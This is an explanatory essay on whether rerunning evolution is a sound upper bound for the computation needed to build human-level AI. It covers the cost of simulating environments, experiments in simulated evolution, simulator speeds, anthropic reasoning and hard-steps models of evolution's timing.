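| Animal | Brain, FLOP/s | Cost of a private Minecraft relative to the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Nematode | 10^4 | 50 million times as much |
| Fruit fly | 1.5 × 10^8 | 3,000 times as much |
| Honeybee | 10^9 | 500 times as much |
| Mouse | 10^12 | half as much |
| Human | 10^15 | one two-thousandth as much |

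For any animal with a brain larger than a mouse's, even running a separate game for each animal adds little computation. Whether the environment matters therefore depends on how much of the rerun consists of small animals, and Cotra's count includes only small animals.

Some of the cost can't be shared at all. The landscape is common property, but each animal has its own body and its own stream of sensations, so the environment term splits into two parts:

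environment = shared landscape + number of animals × (body + senses)

Suppose a simulated worm has 50 segments, each updated 1,000 times a second at 100 operations per update. The body then needs 5 × 10^6 FLOP/s, 500 times as much as the brain, and the bodies of all the worms would take 5 × 10^43 FLOP. A cruder body with ten segments, each updated 100 times a second at ten operations per update, would need 10^4 FLOP/s, the same as the brain. The next table compares these cases.

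| What the simulation includes | FLOP over 10^16 seconds | Relative to 10^41 |
|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft world for all life | 5 × 10^27 | one twenty-trillionth |
| A crude body for each nematode | 10^41 | equal |
| A 50-segment body for each nematode | 5 × 10^43 | 500 times |
| A Minecraft world for each nematode | 5 × 10^48 | 50 million times |
| Atoms, at one operation per second | 10^60 | 10^19 times |

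### The case for a cheap world

Cotra deliberately left out the computation needed to simulate the environment. For a model that learns from text, images or video, the environment is a stored file, which takes almost no computation to supply. She was less sure about a model that has to learn by acting in a simulated world, but still thought the model would probably take most of the computation. Her evidence was that AI systems that play video games used about as much computation as the games themselves, and could still improve if the models grew while the games stayed the same.

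A stored file is limited as a substitute for a world because it can't respond to actions. If an animal turns over a stone that nobody turned over during the recording, the file can't show what is underneath. AlphaGo first learned by imitating human experts and then improved by playing against itself, and a later version skipped the human games. Learning through self-play was possible because a Go board takes very little computation to simulate.

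Shulman and Bostrom go further than Cotra and doubt that the natural environment was a good place to evolve intelligence. They concede that evolution took place in a physically realistic world that did not need to be simulated, and that an engineer could never simulate one with microscopic accuracy. But testing an organism's competence might take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a lifetime. They mention programs that prove theorems in worlds made only of mathematical symbols, and agents that compete in simple game tournaments. An engineer could design such a world to select for abstract reasoning rather than the fast reflexes and sharp eyesight that natural selection often favoured.

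They also considered avoiding simulation by giving the evolving minds robot bodies in the real world. The robots would be expensive and would have to survive and reproduce in the wild. They would also live at the speed of ordinary animals, so important evolutionary developments might take millions of years to repeat.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Sempere by estimating how much computation could go to the environment. If the neurons take 10^25 FLOP/s, the environment can use another 4 × 10^24 without changing the total's order of magnitude. Spread over the Earth's surface of 5 × 10^14 square metres, that is about 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre, or 10^12 per ten-metre square, roughly what he took a high-end graphics card to provide. He thought this was probably enough for detailed physics. Divided among nematodes, the same computation gives each only about 4,000 FLOP/s for its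 surroundings, and Kokotajlo calculated that a proper graphics card for each worm would add seven orders of magnitude. He didn't think the worms mattered much. Divided instead among ten billion creatures of human size, it gives each about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, enough for nearly photographic graphics.

We can't easily leave the worms out of the calculation, because Cotra's total consists of their neural computation. A rerun without them would need much less neural computation and a less detailed environment, but it would no longer be the process that we have seen succeed. The squares also need to exchange whatever crosses their edges, and a program that saves computation by neglecting empty areas has to keep the world consistent when an animal returns to one.

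Time is a more serious obstacle than Kokotajlo's budget suggests. To cover 10^16 seconds of history in one year, a simulation has to run about 300 million times faster than real time. If it updates the world every five milliseconds of simulated time, it has about 16 picoseconds to compute each update, a twentieth of one clock cycle of a modern processor. More processors don't help, because each update depends on the one before. Kokotajlo treated the rerun as a thought experiment about the amount of computation, which this limit doesn't affect. But anyone who meant to carry it out would need a much shorter history, with faster generations or fewer of them.

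### Whether the total is still an upper bound

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem with Kokotajlo's answer. Cotra's forecast assumes that training methods become more efficient over time, at a rate based on progress in machine learning. Software for simulating worlds may not improve at the same rate, so the environment could take up a growing share of the computation. Kokotajlo replied that the anchor hardly affects anyone's forecast. He said that he and the people he knew used 10^41 only as a loose upper limit, and that adding six orders of magnitude would barely change their conclusions. Shah agreed that the anchor deserved little weight, but pointed out that this didn't answer Sempere, who had asked whether the figure could serve as a bound.

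Sempere cared about this because he valued the anchor as an estimate of the computation needed for a rerun of evolution that would very likely work, and the 10^41 figure isn't that estimate if it leaves out the environment. He still recommended mostly small changes to forecasts. He suggested changes of about 0.1% for people who don't particularly care about the anchor, and about 10% for people who greatly favour Cotra's forecast over others and replace the anchor's dates with much later ones. He added that people who rely mainly on the anchor could change their forecasts by much more.

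He also proposed repairing the estimate by finding the least detailed world in which natural selection could still produce intelligence, then calculating how much computation it would take to run. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on the first step and gave up. They had considered limiting the world's detail to what the sharpest animal senses can detect, but microorganisms shaped human evolution even though no one could see them. They spent another five hours on the second step and couldn't work out how the computation would grow with the number of interacting things.

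They also concluded that the repair would take away the anchor's appeal, which is that it rests on what evolution actually needed. The size of a smaller world with fewer animals would be a guess about what might be enough. Shulman and Bostrom's abstract worlds have the same drawback. These worlds may well be better places to evolve intelligence, but no intelligent species has evolved in one, so the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

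### What evolution inside computers has produced

In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), Karl Sims evolved the bodies and brains of simulated creatures together. Each creature was a set of jointed blocks with a small network of artificial neurons, and its genes described both. The world contained gravity, friction, collisions and, for swimmers, a simple approximation of water. Sims scored each creature on a task such as swimming, walking or following a light, kept about the top fifth of the population and produced the next generation from them. A typical run had 300 creatures and 100 generations and took about three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors. At the machine's peak speed, a three-hour run is around 4 × 10^13 FLOP.

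The creatures learned to paddle, crawl and wriggle like snakes, in ways that Sims had not designed. He warned that evolving creatures will exploit any bug that lets them gain energy from nowhere, even a rounding error. When he scored walkers by speed, tall creatures could win by falling over, so he let each creature collapse before he started the test. A simulation that takes little compute can evidently be enough for locomotion, but only if the creatures can't exploit its errors. This is harder to ensure in longer searches, because a search using 10^41 FLOP would give creatures far more chances to find a flaw.

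Avida is a program that simulates no physics. Its organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for processor time. Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how complexity evolves. The ancestral organism could only copy itself. Organisms received extra processor time for performing any of nine logical operations on numbers from their surroundings, with larger rewards for harder operations. The hardest, called EQU, checks whether two numbers match at each binary digit, and the shortest known program for it takes 19 instructions.

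EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In a control experiment, Lenski and colleagues ran 50 more populations in which only EQU earned a reward, and it evolved in none of them, even though they tested more programs. The control populations tested an average of about 21 million different programs each, compared with 12 million in the populations that received all the rewards. The two environments were equally simple and took equally little computation to simulate. They differed only in whether they rewarded the intermediate steps.

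This result supports Shulman and Bostrom's view that an engineer should think about what a world rewards before adding physical detail. It also shows that their proposal is hard to carry out without knowing which intermediate steps to reward. Lenski and colleagues could reward the simpler operations that lead to EQU because they knew what those were, but nobody has a similar list for general intelligence. The natural world supplied the intermediate rewards, perhaps because it contained so many ways to survive and reproduce, and we don't know which of those an engineer could leave out.

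Agrim Gupta, Silvio Savarese and colleagues tested the effect of a richer world directly in *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (2021). Their simulated animals, called unimals, started from a central node and gained or lost parts from one generation to the next. Evolution changed only the body. Each new animal had to learn to control its body from scratch through five million interactions with its surroundings, and its performance after learning determined whether it reproduced.

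Gupta and colleagues evolved separate populations in three worlds: flat ground, ground with hills and obstacles, and similar rough ground on which the animal also had to push a box to a target. Each run trained about 4,000 bodies over a total of about 2 × 10^10 interactions and took about 16 hours on 1,152 processors. They then gave the best bodies from each world new tasks, again with untrained brains. Bodies from the most demanding world learned most of these tasks better than bodies from flat ground. Over about ten generations, the animals also evolved to learn faster, although the scoring did not reward speed of learning.

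A more varied world produced better bodies, at least over the small range that Gupta and colleagues tried. Simulating the physics of hills and boxes took little more computation than simulating flat ground. The experiment doesn't show how far adding variety would keep improving bodies, or whether it would also improve brains.

All these experiments are tiny compared with 10^41 FLOP. If each of Gupta's processors performed 10^10 FLOP/s, a run took less than 10^18 FLOP, which is more than 23 orders of magnitude smaller. Simulated evolution also tends to produce little that is new once the creatures have solved the problems in their world. Researchers who study open-ended evolution are looking for systems that keep producing novelty.

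Recent work has replaced blind mutation with language models. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues kept an archive of programming agents, each of which could rewrite its own code. Rewritten agents that still worked were added to the archive and could become parents themselves. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. A variant of the system that built only on the latest agent improved much less, which suggests that keeping apparently unpromising lineages helped.

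*Digital Red Queen* (2026), by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, used Core War, a 1980s game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a shared computer memory. A language model wrote each new program to beat all the earlier ones. Over many rounds, the programs did better against human-written opponents that had not been used in the process, and separate runs converged on similar behaviour. Simulating the memory takes very little computation, and almost all the difficulty comes from the other programs. If opponents can supply most of the richness an evolving mind needs, then much of the environment term is already included in Cotra's estimate of neural computation, which counts predators and rivals along with all other animals.

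But both systems started with a model already trained on a vast amount of human writing, so they are good evidence about how to search with such a model and weak evidence about how rich an environment must be for intelligence to evolve from scratch.

### How fast simulators run

Graphics processors, or GPUs, can now run thousands of copies of a small simulated world at once. MuJoCo, a physics simulator maintained by Google DeepMind, can run about a million steps a second for a simple humanoid body on one A100, a GPU from 2020, according to its documentation. If each step covers five milliseconds of simulated time, one GPU can simulate about 5,000 bodies in real time. If the GPU rents for two dollars an hour, simulating one body for a year costs less than four dollars. In March 2025 the chip company NVIDIA announced a new version of the simulator that it said made some robot training more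 than 70 times as fast.

The A100's peak speed is about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so each body takes at most 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s. That is 1/250,000 of the computation of a human brain, but 400,000 times that of a nematode's. Simulating bodies of this quality for all of Cotra's worms would take 4 × 10^46 FLOP. Simulating them only for the roughly 2 × 10^17 larger land arthropods, such as ants and beetles, and the much rarer vertebrates would take about 8 × 10^42 FLOP. This is still about ten times the 6 × 10^41 FLOP estimated for neural computation from measured animal counts.

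Games can take less computation to run than Minecraft and still require exploration and planning. Michael Matthews and colleagues wrote *Craftax* (2024), a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft, to run entirely on a GPU. In its easier version, an agent can play a billion steps and learn from them in under an hour on one GPU. At 10^14 FLOP/s, that is at most 4 × 10^8 FLOP per step, including the learning.

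Another approach is to replace the physics with a world model, a neural network trained to predict what a world will do next. This can take much less computation than simulating the world directly, or much more. DeepMind's GraphCast (2023), trained on decades of weather records, produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single machine, while the conventional method needs a supercomputer. Oasis, which Decart released in 2024, generates a playable imitation of Minecraft at 20 frames a second on an H100, a GPU with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. Measured by peak speed, it needs 2,000 times the hardware of the real game, and giving every nematode its own copy would take 10^52 FLOP.

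World models also have short memories. Genie 3, which DeepMind announced in August 2025, creates a world from a written description and lets a user walk around in it at 24 frames a second, but its worlds stayed consistent for only a few minutes. Simulating natural selection requires a world that lasts for many generations, in which food that one animal has eaten is no longer there for the next.

An individual agent can already learn something useful in such a world. Danijar Hafner and colleagues trained an agent, *Dreamer 4* (2025), to play Minecraft entirely inside a world model learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. The agent occasionally mined a diamond in the real game, which can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. However, the recordings cover what human players tend to do. An evolving population would eventually try things that no player had tried, and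 the model's predictions of the results would be unreliable.

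## What our own existence can tell us about how hard intelligence was to evolve

An engineer with a good enough simulated world still needs to know how many times to run it. Evolution on Earth reached human-level intelligence in a single run. If most planets with life produce such intelligence, one or two reruns should be enough. If only one in a thousand does, the engineer would need about 3,000 reruns for a 95% chance of at least one success, which would raise the total from 10^41 FLOP for one run to 3 × 10^44. At one in 10^1000, the odds in Shulman and Bostrom's hard case, the total would be around 10^1041 FLOP, and no plausible improvement in search could offset that.

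Because of the observation selection effect, we can't tell from our own history whether intelligence was easy or hard to evolve. Shulman's talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* compares intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we probably wouldn't find it on Earth, so its presence here is good evidence that it isn't. We can't reason the same way about intelligence, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where it had evolved, however hard that was.

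The timing of Earth's luck also matters. A planet that never gets beyond bacteria adds nothing to the total neural computation, and an engineer who starts from simulated neurons skips that stage anyway. Luck could make 10^41 too low mostly if evolution needed it after the first neurons appeared, or for the design of the neurons themselves.

### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main proposals with an imaginary coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person wakes in a separate numbered room and knows the set-up. You find that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

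Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if drawn at random from all the observers in your reference class, here everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, the chance was only 10 in 1,000. The probability of heads is therefore

(½ × 1) ÷ (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/100) = 100/101

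The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. Tails produces a hundred times as many people as heads, so before you see your room number, you should think tails is a hundred times as likely. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, so the two updates cancel.

| | Probability of heads before seeing the number | Probability of heads after |
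|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The SSA answer depends on the reference class. If the class includes only people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms, the probability of heads stays at one half. Adding SIA removes this dependence. A larger class gains weight because it has more members, but loses exactly as much because people in your situation make up a smaller share of it.

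Shulman illustrates the appeal of SIA with a radio show that tosses a coin, then calls one random number from the phone directory if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. Anyone who gets a call should think tails is about 100 times as likely as heads. SIA treats existing like getting a call, which is disputable because there is no list of possible people from which those who exist are drawn.

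### Under SIA, intelligence is probably easy

If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers. Under SIA, someone who starts out undecided between Shulman and Bostrom's two worlds should therefore conclude that the easy one is about 10^1000 times as likely. Even if the biological evidence favoured the hard world by a trillion trillion to one, the odds would still be 10^976 to one in favour of the easy world. Shulman and Bostrom say that a believer in SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent on the easy world.

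However, SIA counts only observers who see what we see, so it does not favour the easiest possible evolution. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If intelligence usually arose quickly, there would be more civilisations but fewer that arrived as late as ours. Taken alone, this timing favours a middling difficulty, at which intelligence usually evolves on an Earth-like planet but typically takes several billion years.

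We also see no aliens. If intelligence were common, some earlier civilisation might have settled the Earth before humans evolved, or at least made itself visible. Something must prevent this, and SIA favours obstacles that come after intelligence evolves, such as the impossibility of interstellar travel, because they allow for many civilisations like ours. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even a 0.1% initial credence in such explanations would grow enough to outweigh the view that intelligence is rare. Katja Grace argued that a powerful AI should be good at overcoming obstacles to space travel, so SIA and the absence of visible aliens together count against AI that powerful.

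*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) applies SIA by multiplying the prior probability of each model of the universe by the total number of observers in it, a number it describes as probably hopeless to model. But this total cancels out when we also multiply by the fraction of observers who see what we do, so we only need to count the observers who find themselves on an old planet and see no alien civilizations.

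The simulation argument complicates even that number. Advanced civilisations might run simulations containing conscious beings with our observations, and these could far outnumber the originals. SIA would then turn a small credence that we are simulated into near certainty. It would favour intelligence being common enough for civilisations to claim most of the resources suitable for computing. Beyond that point, more civilisations would add few observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. SIA therefore rules out intelligence being so rare that rerunning evolution would be hopeless, but it doesn't show that one rerun would be enough. For example, one success per million planets could be consistent with SIA, and if all the luck came after neurons evolved, that would raise the estimate from 10^41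 FLOP to 10^47.

Many philosophers think SIA justifies too much confidence. Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. In the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment, physicists are about to test two theories, one of which predicts vastly more observers than the other. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the theory with more observers almost certain. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* treats this as a serious problem for SIA. The paper finds no compelling evidence for SIA except that it cancels the Doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the sequence of all humans that extinction is closer than we would otherwise think.

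### Under SSA, the answer depends on other species

If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. Under SSA, our existence therefore does not favour either possibility. Our having nervous systems, or any other innovation that intelligence requires, likewise is not evidence of how hard that innovation was to evolve.

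Finding a trait on Earth can still be evidence of how common it is elsewhere, provided observers could exist without it. Suppose we are undecided about whether echolocation appears on 1% or 100% of planets with observers. Finding it on Earth makes the common case a hundred times as likely as the rare one. To learn how hard intelligence was to evolve, we therefore need facts that our existence didn't guarantee. These include the dates of the main evolutionary steps and cases of convergent evolution, in which the same trait appears independently in separate lineages. Octopuses, for example, became clever separately from our ancestors, and our existence didn't require them to.

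| Animal | Last common ancestor with humans | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Octopus | At least 560 million years ago | Memory, visual communication, tool use |
| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Toolmaking, hiding food, deceiving thieves |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Tool use, number sense, recognising themselves in a mirror |

The ancestor we share with octopuses and nematodes was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles have. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

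These cases are evidence against the idea that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to complex learning and tool use. Most lineages never got that far, but the 10^41 figure already accounts for them because it is based on a count of all animals.

The effect on our overall view is moderate. Suppose we start with a 50% credence that intelligence was extremely hard to evolve, made up of 20% that the hard part came before neurons, 15% that it came between the first neurons and a crow-like brain, and 15% that it came between a crow-like brain and a human one. Ruling out the middle possibility lowers that credence only from 50% to 41%. But the probability that the hard part came after neurons, which matters more to the anchor, falls from 30% to 18%.

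### Whether birds and mammals evolved their brain circuits separately

The more of their brain crows share with us by descent, the weaker the evidence they provide about how hard intelligence was to evolve. If the circuits behind their intelligence already existed in an ancestor of both birds and mammals, evolution may have needed great luck to produce them, and crows would show only what could evolve once those circuits existed.

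Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) traces this dispute to the 1960s. Mammals do much of their complex processing in the neocortex, a six-layered sheet on the outside of the brain. Birds have nothing that looks like it, but the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten found similar circuits in a region of the bird brain called the dorsal ventricular ridge. In 1969 he concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later found that the neocortex and the ridge grow from different parts of the embryo, and concluded that they had evolved independently.

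*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025) compared how sensory circuits develop in chicks, mice and geckos. In all three animals, sensory information passes through a chain of three kinds of neuron. The first receives the signal, the second combines it with other signals, and the third sends the result to the rest of the brain. The team labelled new neurons at different stages of growth and found that chicks and mice build this chain in different orders. The receiving neurons form first in the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, while in the mouse other neurons form before them. The part of the embryo that produces the chick's circuit mostly produces the amygdala and smell-related areas in mammals. The team concluded that the circuits evolved separately and converged on a similar design after the ancestors of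 mammals split from those of birds and reptiles about 320 million years ago.

This conclusion assumes that an inherited circuit would keep developing in the same way. Some biologists instead treat cells as inherited if they use the same genes, wherever they grow. Genetic comparisons give mixed results. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi et al., 2025) found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, which quiet other neurons, with mammals and reptiles, but that excitatory neurons, which activate others, have diverged in most of the regions studied. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck et al., 2025) used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that control gene activity, and found that excitatory neurons in one part of the bird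 forebrain closely resemble neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian neocortex.

Specialists still disagree about whether Puelles or Karten was right. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was, while Onur Güntürkün, a former member of Karten's laboratory, thought the results fit Karten's view better. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* also describes the debate between competing models of forebrain evolution as unresolved.

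Marco Grillo, one of Rueda-Alaña's co-authors, compares the brain circuits of birds and mammals to the wings of birds and bats in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025). Birds and bats evolved wings separately, but both evolved them from a forelimb inherited from a common ancestor. In the same way, birds and mammals could have evolved their circuit arrangements independently while using inherited kinds of neuron. Crows would then be evidence that the arrangement is easy to evolve, but not that the kinds of neuron are. Octopuses are better evidence about the neurons, because their brains have little in common with ours beyond being made of them.

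### Luck that separate lineages could still hide

All these animals started with neurons, and Shulman and Bostrom treat nervous systems as having evolved only once. Some obscure feature of the wormlike ancestor might have been very unlikely to evolve but essential to every intelligent animal since. Eyes similarly evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which were already present in the common ancestor. If comb jellies evolved neurons separately, which zoologists have not settled, neurons are less likely to have required such luck. Engineers could also copy a lucky feature from living animals without needing the same luck, provided that neuroscientists had identified it.

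The hard part could also lie between clever animals and us, if octopus or crow brains can't be extended to human-level thought. In his talk, Shulman gives three interpretations of animal intelligence: human-level intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, there is a hard step between clever animals and humans, or the common ancestor had an unusually extensible brain. We can't tell which is right from the existence of clever animals alone.

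The lack of another species at our level is only weak evidence that the last stretch was hard. Humans have driven many species to extinction, including all the other hominids, and are now the dominant tool users. If the first intelligent species usually prevents a second, most civilisations will find themselves alone even where intelligence evolves easily. A second species has also had little time to appear. Our species is about 300,000 years old, so even if another lineage were certain to reach our level at some random point in a particular 100-million-year period, the chance of it doing so within our history would be only 0.3%.

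### The long stagnation before the asteroid

A further objection is that crows and elephants may owe their intelligence to the same accident that allowed ours. *Was the K-T event a Great Filter?*, a forum post, uses fossil estimates of the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. The highest values seem to have stagnated through the Mesozoic, the age of the dinosaurs (about 252 to 66 million years ago), and rose only after the asteroid impact that ended it. The post infers that life had settled into a state that didn't reward intelligence, and might have stayed there without the impact. A much larger impact could have killed off the lineages that later became intelligent, so Earth may have needed one of roughly the right size.

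If this is right, crows and elephants are not fully independent evidence, because their lineages benefited from the same impact. The evidence from octopuses is less affected, since we have no reason to assume the impact changed life in the sea in the same way. But their soft bodies leave few fossils, so we can't check whether their brains stagnated too. Relative brain size is also a doubtful measure of intelligence. Güntürkün notes that a bird with a 10-gram brain can do much of what a chimpanzee does with a 400-gram brain.

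The objection matters less to an engineer than to someone estimating how many planets have intelligent life. If one planet in a hundred received a suitable impact, rerunning evolution without intervening might take a hundred attempts. But an engineer who noticed that brains had stopped improving could remove the dominant animals and continue from the same point. Noticing this would take the most computation, because the stagnation lasted nearly 190 million years.

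### Whether the special rules are needed

Some physicists and philosophers reject the choice between SSA and SIA. In *Are We Typical?* (2007), Hartle and Srednicki point out that we know we exist but have no evidence that a random process selected us, and no data on extraterrestrial observers to compare ourselves with. They argue that a theory can predict what we might see without assuming that we are typical. In a reply, *Typicality Defended* (2007), Don Page agrees that a theory isn't wrong merely because it makes us atypical, but argues that our observations are less likely under such a theory, which counts against it. *Prediction and typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015) adds that if a theory implies many copies of everything we know, conditioning on what we know may not be enough to predict what we will see next. We would still need some assumption about which copies we resemble,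 and assuming that we are typical could be wrong.

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proposes replacing both rules with ordinary probability. We should condition on all our evidence, including every detail of our memories, but leave out which observer in the universe we are. Our evidence is then that someone with exactly these memories exists. If each civilisation has a tiny chance of containing such a person, the chance that one exists somewhere grows in proportion to the number of civilisations, until it approaches certainty. The hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily therefore gains about as much support as it does under SIA, and Neal finds that the two methods agree wherever it is clear how to apply SIA.

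We can also condition by treating Earth as a random draw from planets that have human-level intelligence. Then, as under SSA, the fact that we evolved favours neither world, and we again have to look to octopuses for evidence. Both methods use ordinary conditioning, so even if we drop the names SSA and SIA, there is still a disagreement about what exactly we learn by finding that we exist.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, examines a related argument about catastrophes. Several researchers have argued that disasters look rarer than they are because of the "anthropic shadow", the set of histories we cannot observe because everyone in them is dead. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption before each generation, and life survives only one eruption in ten. In histories where life survives, eruptions occur before only about one generation in eleven. Survivors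 who took this frequency as the true risk would seem to underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5.

Thomas replies that this overlooks what survival itself shows. Let P be the chance of an eruption before each generation and Q the chance of surviving one. The probability of a particular history with k eruptions in n generations, none of them fatal, is

(P × Q)^k × (1 − P)^(n − k)

The factor Q^k is the same for every value of P, so the value of P that best explains the record is k/n, the observed frequency. With ten eruptions in 110 generations, a chance of one in eleven explains the record more than 10^18 times better than a chance of one half. If the chance were one half, life would almost certainly have ended long ago. A Martian historian, whose existence never depended on events on Earth, would reach the same estimate from the same record. In Thomas's view, it makes no difference that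 people on Earth could not have observed a fatal eruption. He acknowledges that his argument uses a contested principle about when to match one's beliefs to known chances.

If the same reasoning applied to intelligence, Earth's success would be strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily, even though we could not have observed a failure. Whether it applies depends on why we are considering Earth. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and learns little about the diet from the fact that none died young. If the researcher had instead chosen ten people at random in their youth and all had reached 100, the result would be impressive. A Martian who chose Earth four billion years ago and watched it produce humans would be like the second researcher. We are more like the first, since we chose Earth because we live here. If the only civilisation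 had arisen on another planet, its inhabitants would be asking the same question about their planet.

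## Hard-steps models and the timing of evolution on Earth

Our existence implies that intelligence evolved on Earth, but not when it evolved. Humans arrived more than four billion years after the Earth became habitable, and perhaps a billion years before the brightening Sun makes it uninhabitable. These two intervals give some evidence of how many improbable steps evolution had to take, and so of how much luck an engineer who reran it would need.

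### Carter's argument

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter compared three lengths of time. The first is how long intelligence took to evolve on Earth, about 4 billion years. The second is how long the Earth can support life, about 5.5 billion years by more recent estimates than his. The third is how long intelligence would take to evolve on average on a planet like ours if the planet lasted forever. Nobody knows this average, but it depends on chemistry and biology, while the Earth's habitable lifetime depends mostly on the physics of the Sun, so there is no obvious reason for the two to be similar. If we spread our credence evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^6 to 10^16 years, only a tenth of it falls between one and ten billion years.

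Carter therefore set aside the possibility that intelligence usually takes about as long to evolve as its star lasts. If it usually evolves much faster, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually takes much longer, most planets become uninhabitable before it appears. On the few where it does appear, it must do so while the planet is still habitable, so the inhabitants will see roughly what we see. He concluded that the evolution of intelligence on Earth was very improbable and that observers like us are rare.

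The argument assumes that nothing else delayed evolution. It also relies on SSA or a similar assumption, because under SIA the larger number of observers in the easy case outweighs the evidence from timing.

### Why successful histories look alike

Carter explained the improbability by proposing that evolution had to pass a few hard steps, each of which takes longer on average than the planet has. The simplest version of the model has n such steps in a fixed order. Once one step is complete, the next has a constant chance of happening each year. If step i takes τ_i years on average, the chance of completing all of them within T years is

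P ≈ T^n ÷ (n! × τ_1 × τ_2 × … × τ_n)

The n! appears because n events scattered at random over a period fall in the required order with probability 1/n!. The formula holds when T is much shorter than every τ. Doubling the time available then doubles the chance of success if there is one hard step, but multiplies it by 128 if there are seven.

The difficulty of the steps affects how often planets complete all n of them within the window, but not when the steps tend to occur on the planets that do. On those planets, all possible timings of the n steps, in order, are about equally likely. The steps therefore divide the window, of length T, into n + 1 intervals with the same average length, T/(n + 1), including the interval between the last step and the end of the window.

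In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) illustrates this with a person who has one hour to pick five locks in order by trial and error. Each lock has more dials than the one before, so it takes ten times as long to open on average. The last column covers only the rare cases in which the person opens all five within the hour.

| Lock | Usual average time (hours) | Average time in successful hours |
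|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

The easy locks take about their usual time. The two hardest take equally long, although one is ten times as hard as the other. Replacing the last lock with one that takes a million years would barely change the table. Fossil dates can therefore help estimate how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were.

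### Seven steps, and the last six million years

The simplest estimate of n, the number of hard steps, uses the time life on Earth has left. Carter thought life had about ten billion years in total, with roughly half still to come, which fits one hard step and allows two at most. Climate models later lowered the estimate of the remaining time to about 1.1 billion years out of a total of 5.5 billion. The expected remaining time with n hard steps is 5.5/(n + 1) billion years, and setting this equal to 1.1 billion gives n = 4.

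This is a loose estimate, because the time left over varies a great deal between successful planets. If there are n hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish as early as we did is (4.4/5.5)^n, or 0.8^n. For seven steps this is 21%, the figure Shulman and Bostrom take from Hanson, which gives little reason to reject seven steps. With 20 steps, though, only 1% of successful planets would be as early as Earth, and with 100 steps only about two in ten billion. Selection effects can therefore hide a few extremely unlikely steps, but not hundreds of less unlikely ones spread across the whole history of life. If the Earth has 1.8 billion years left, a more recent estimate, the figure for seven steps falls from 21% to 9%, which makes the limit on the number of steps somewhat tighter.

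The same model applies to the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Suppose there were seven hard steps and humans completed the last one only recently. The other six would be scattered at random over the previous 4.4 billion years, and the chance that any of them fell within the last six million is about 0.8%. So it is very unlikely that two hard steps happened after the split, or that a hard step became possible only at the split and was completed in the six million years since.

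The model does allow one hard step to have ended in that period after a much longer wait. Observers appear soon after the last step, so they always find that it was recent. If mammals had been capable of evolving language for 200 million years before one species did, the step would be both hard and recent. Hanson makes the stronger claim that our ancestors probably passed at most one hard step in the last hundred million years. With the seven to nine steps he favours, the chance of a second one in that period is 13 to 17%, so his claim is likely to be true but far from certain.

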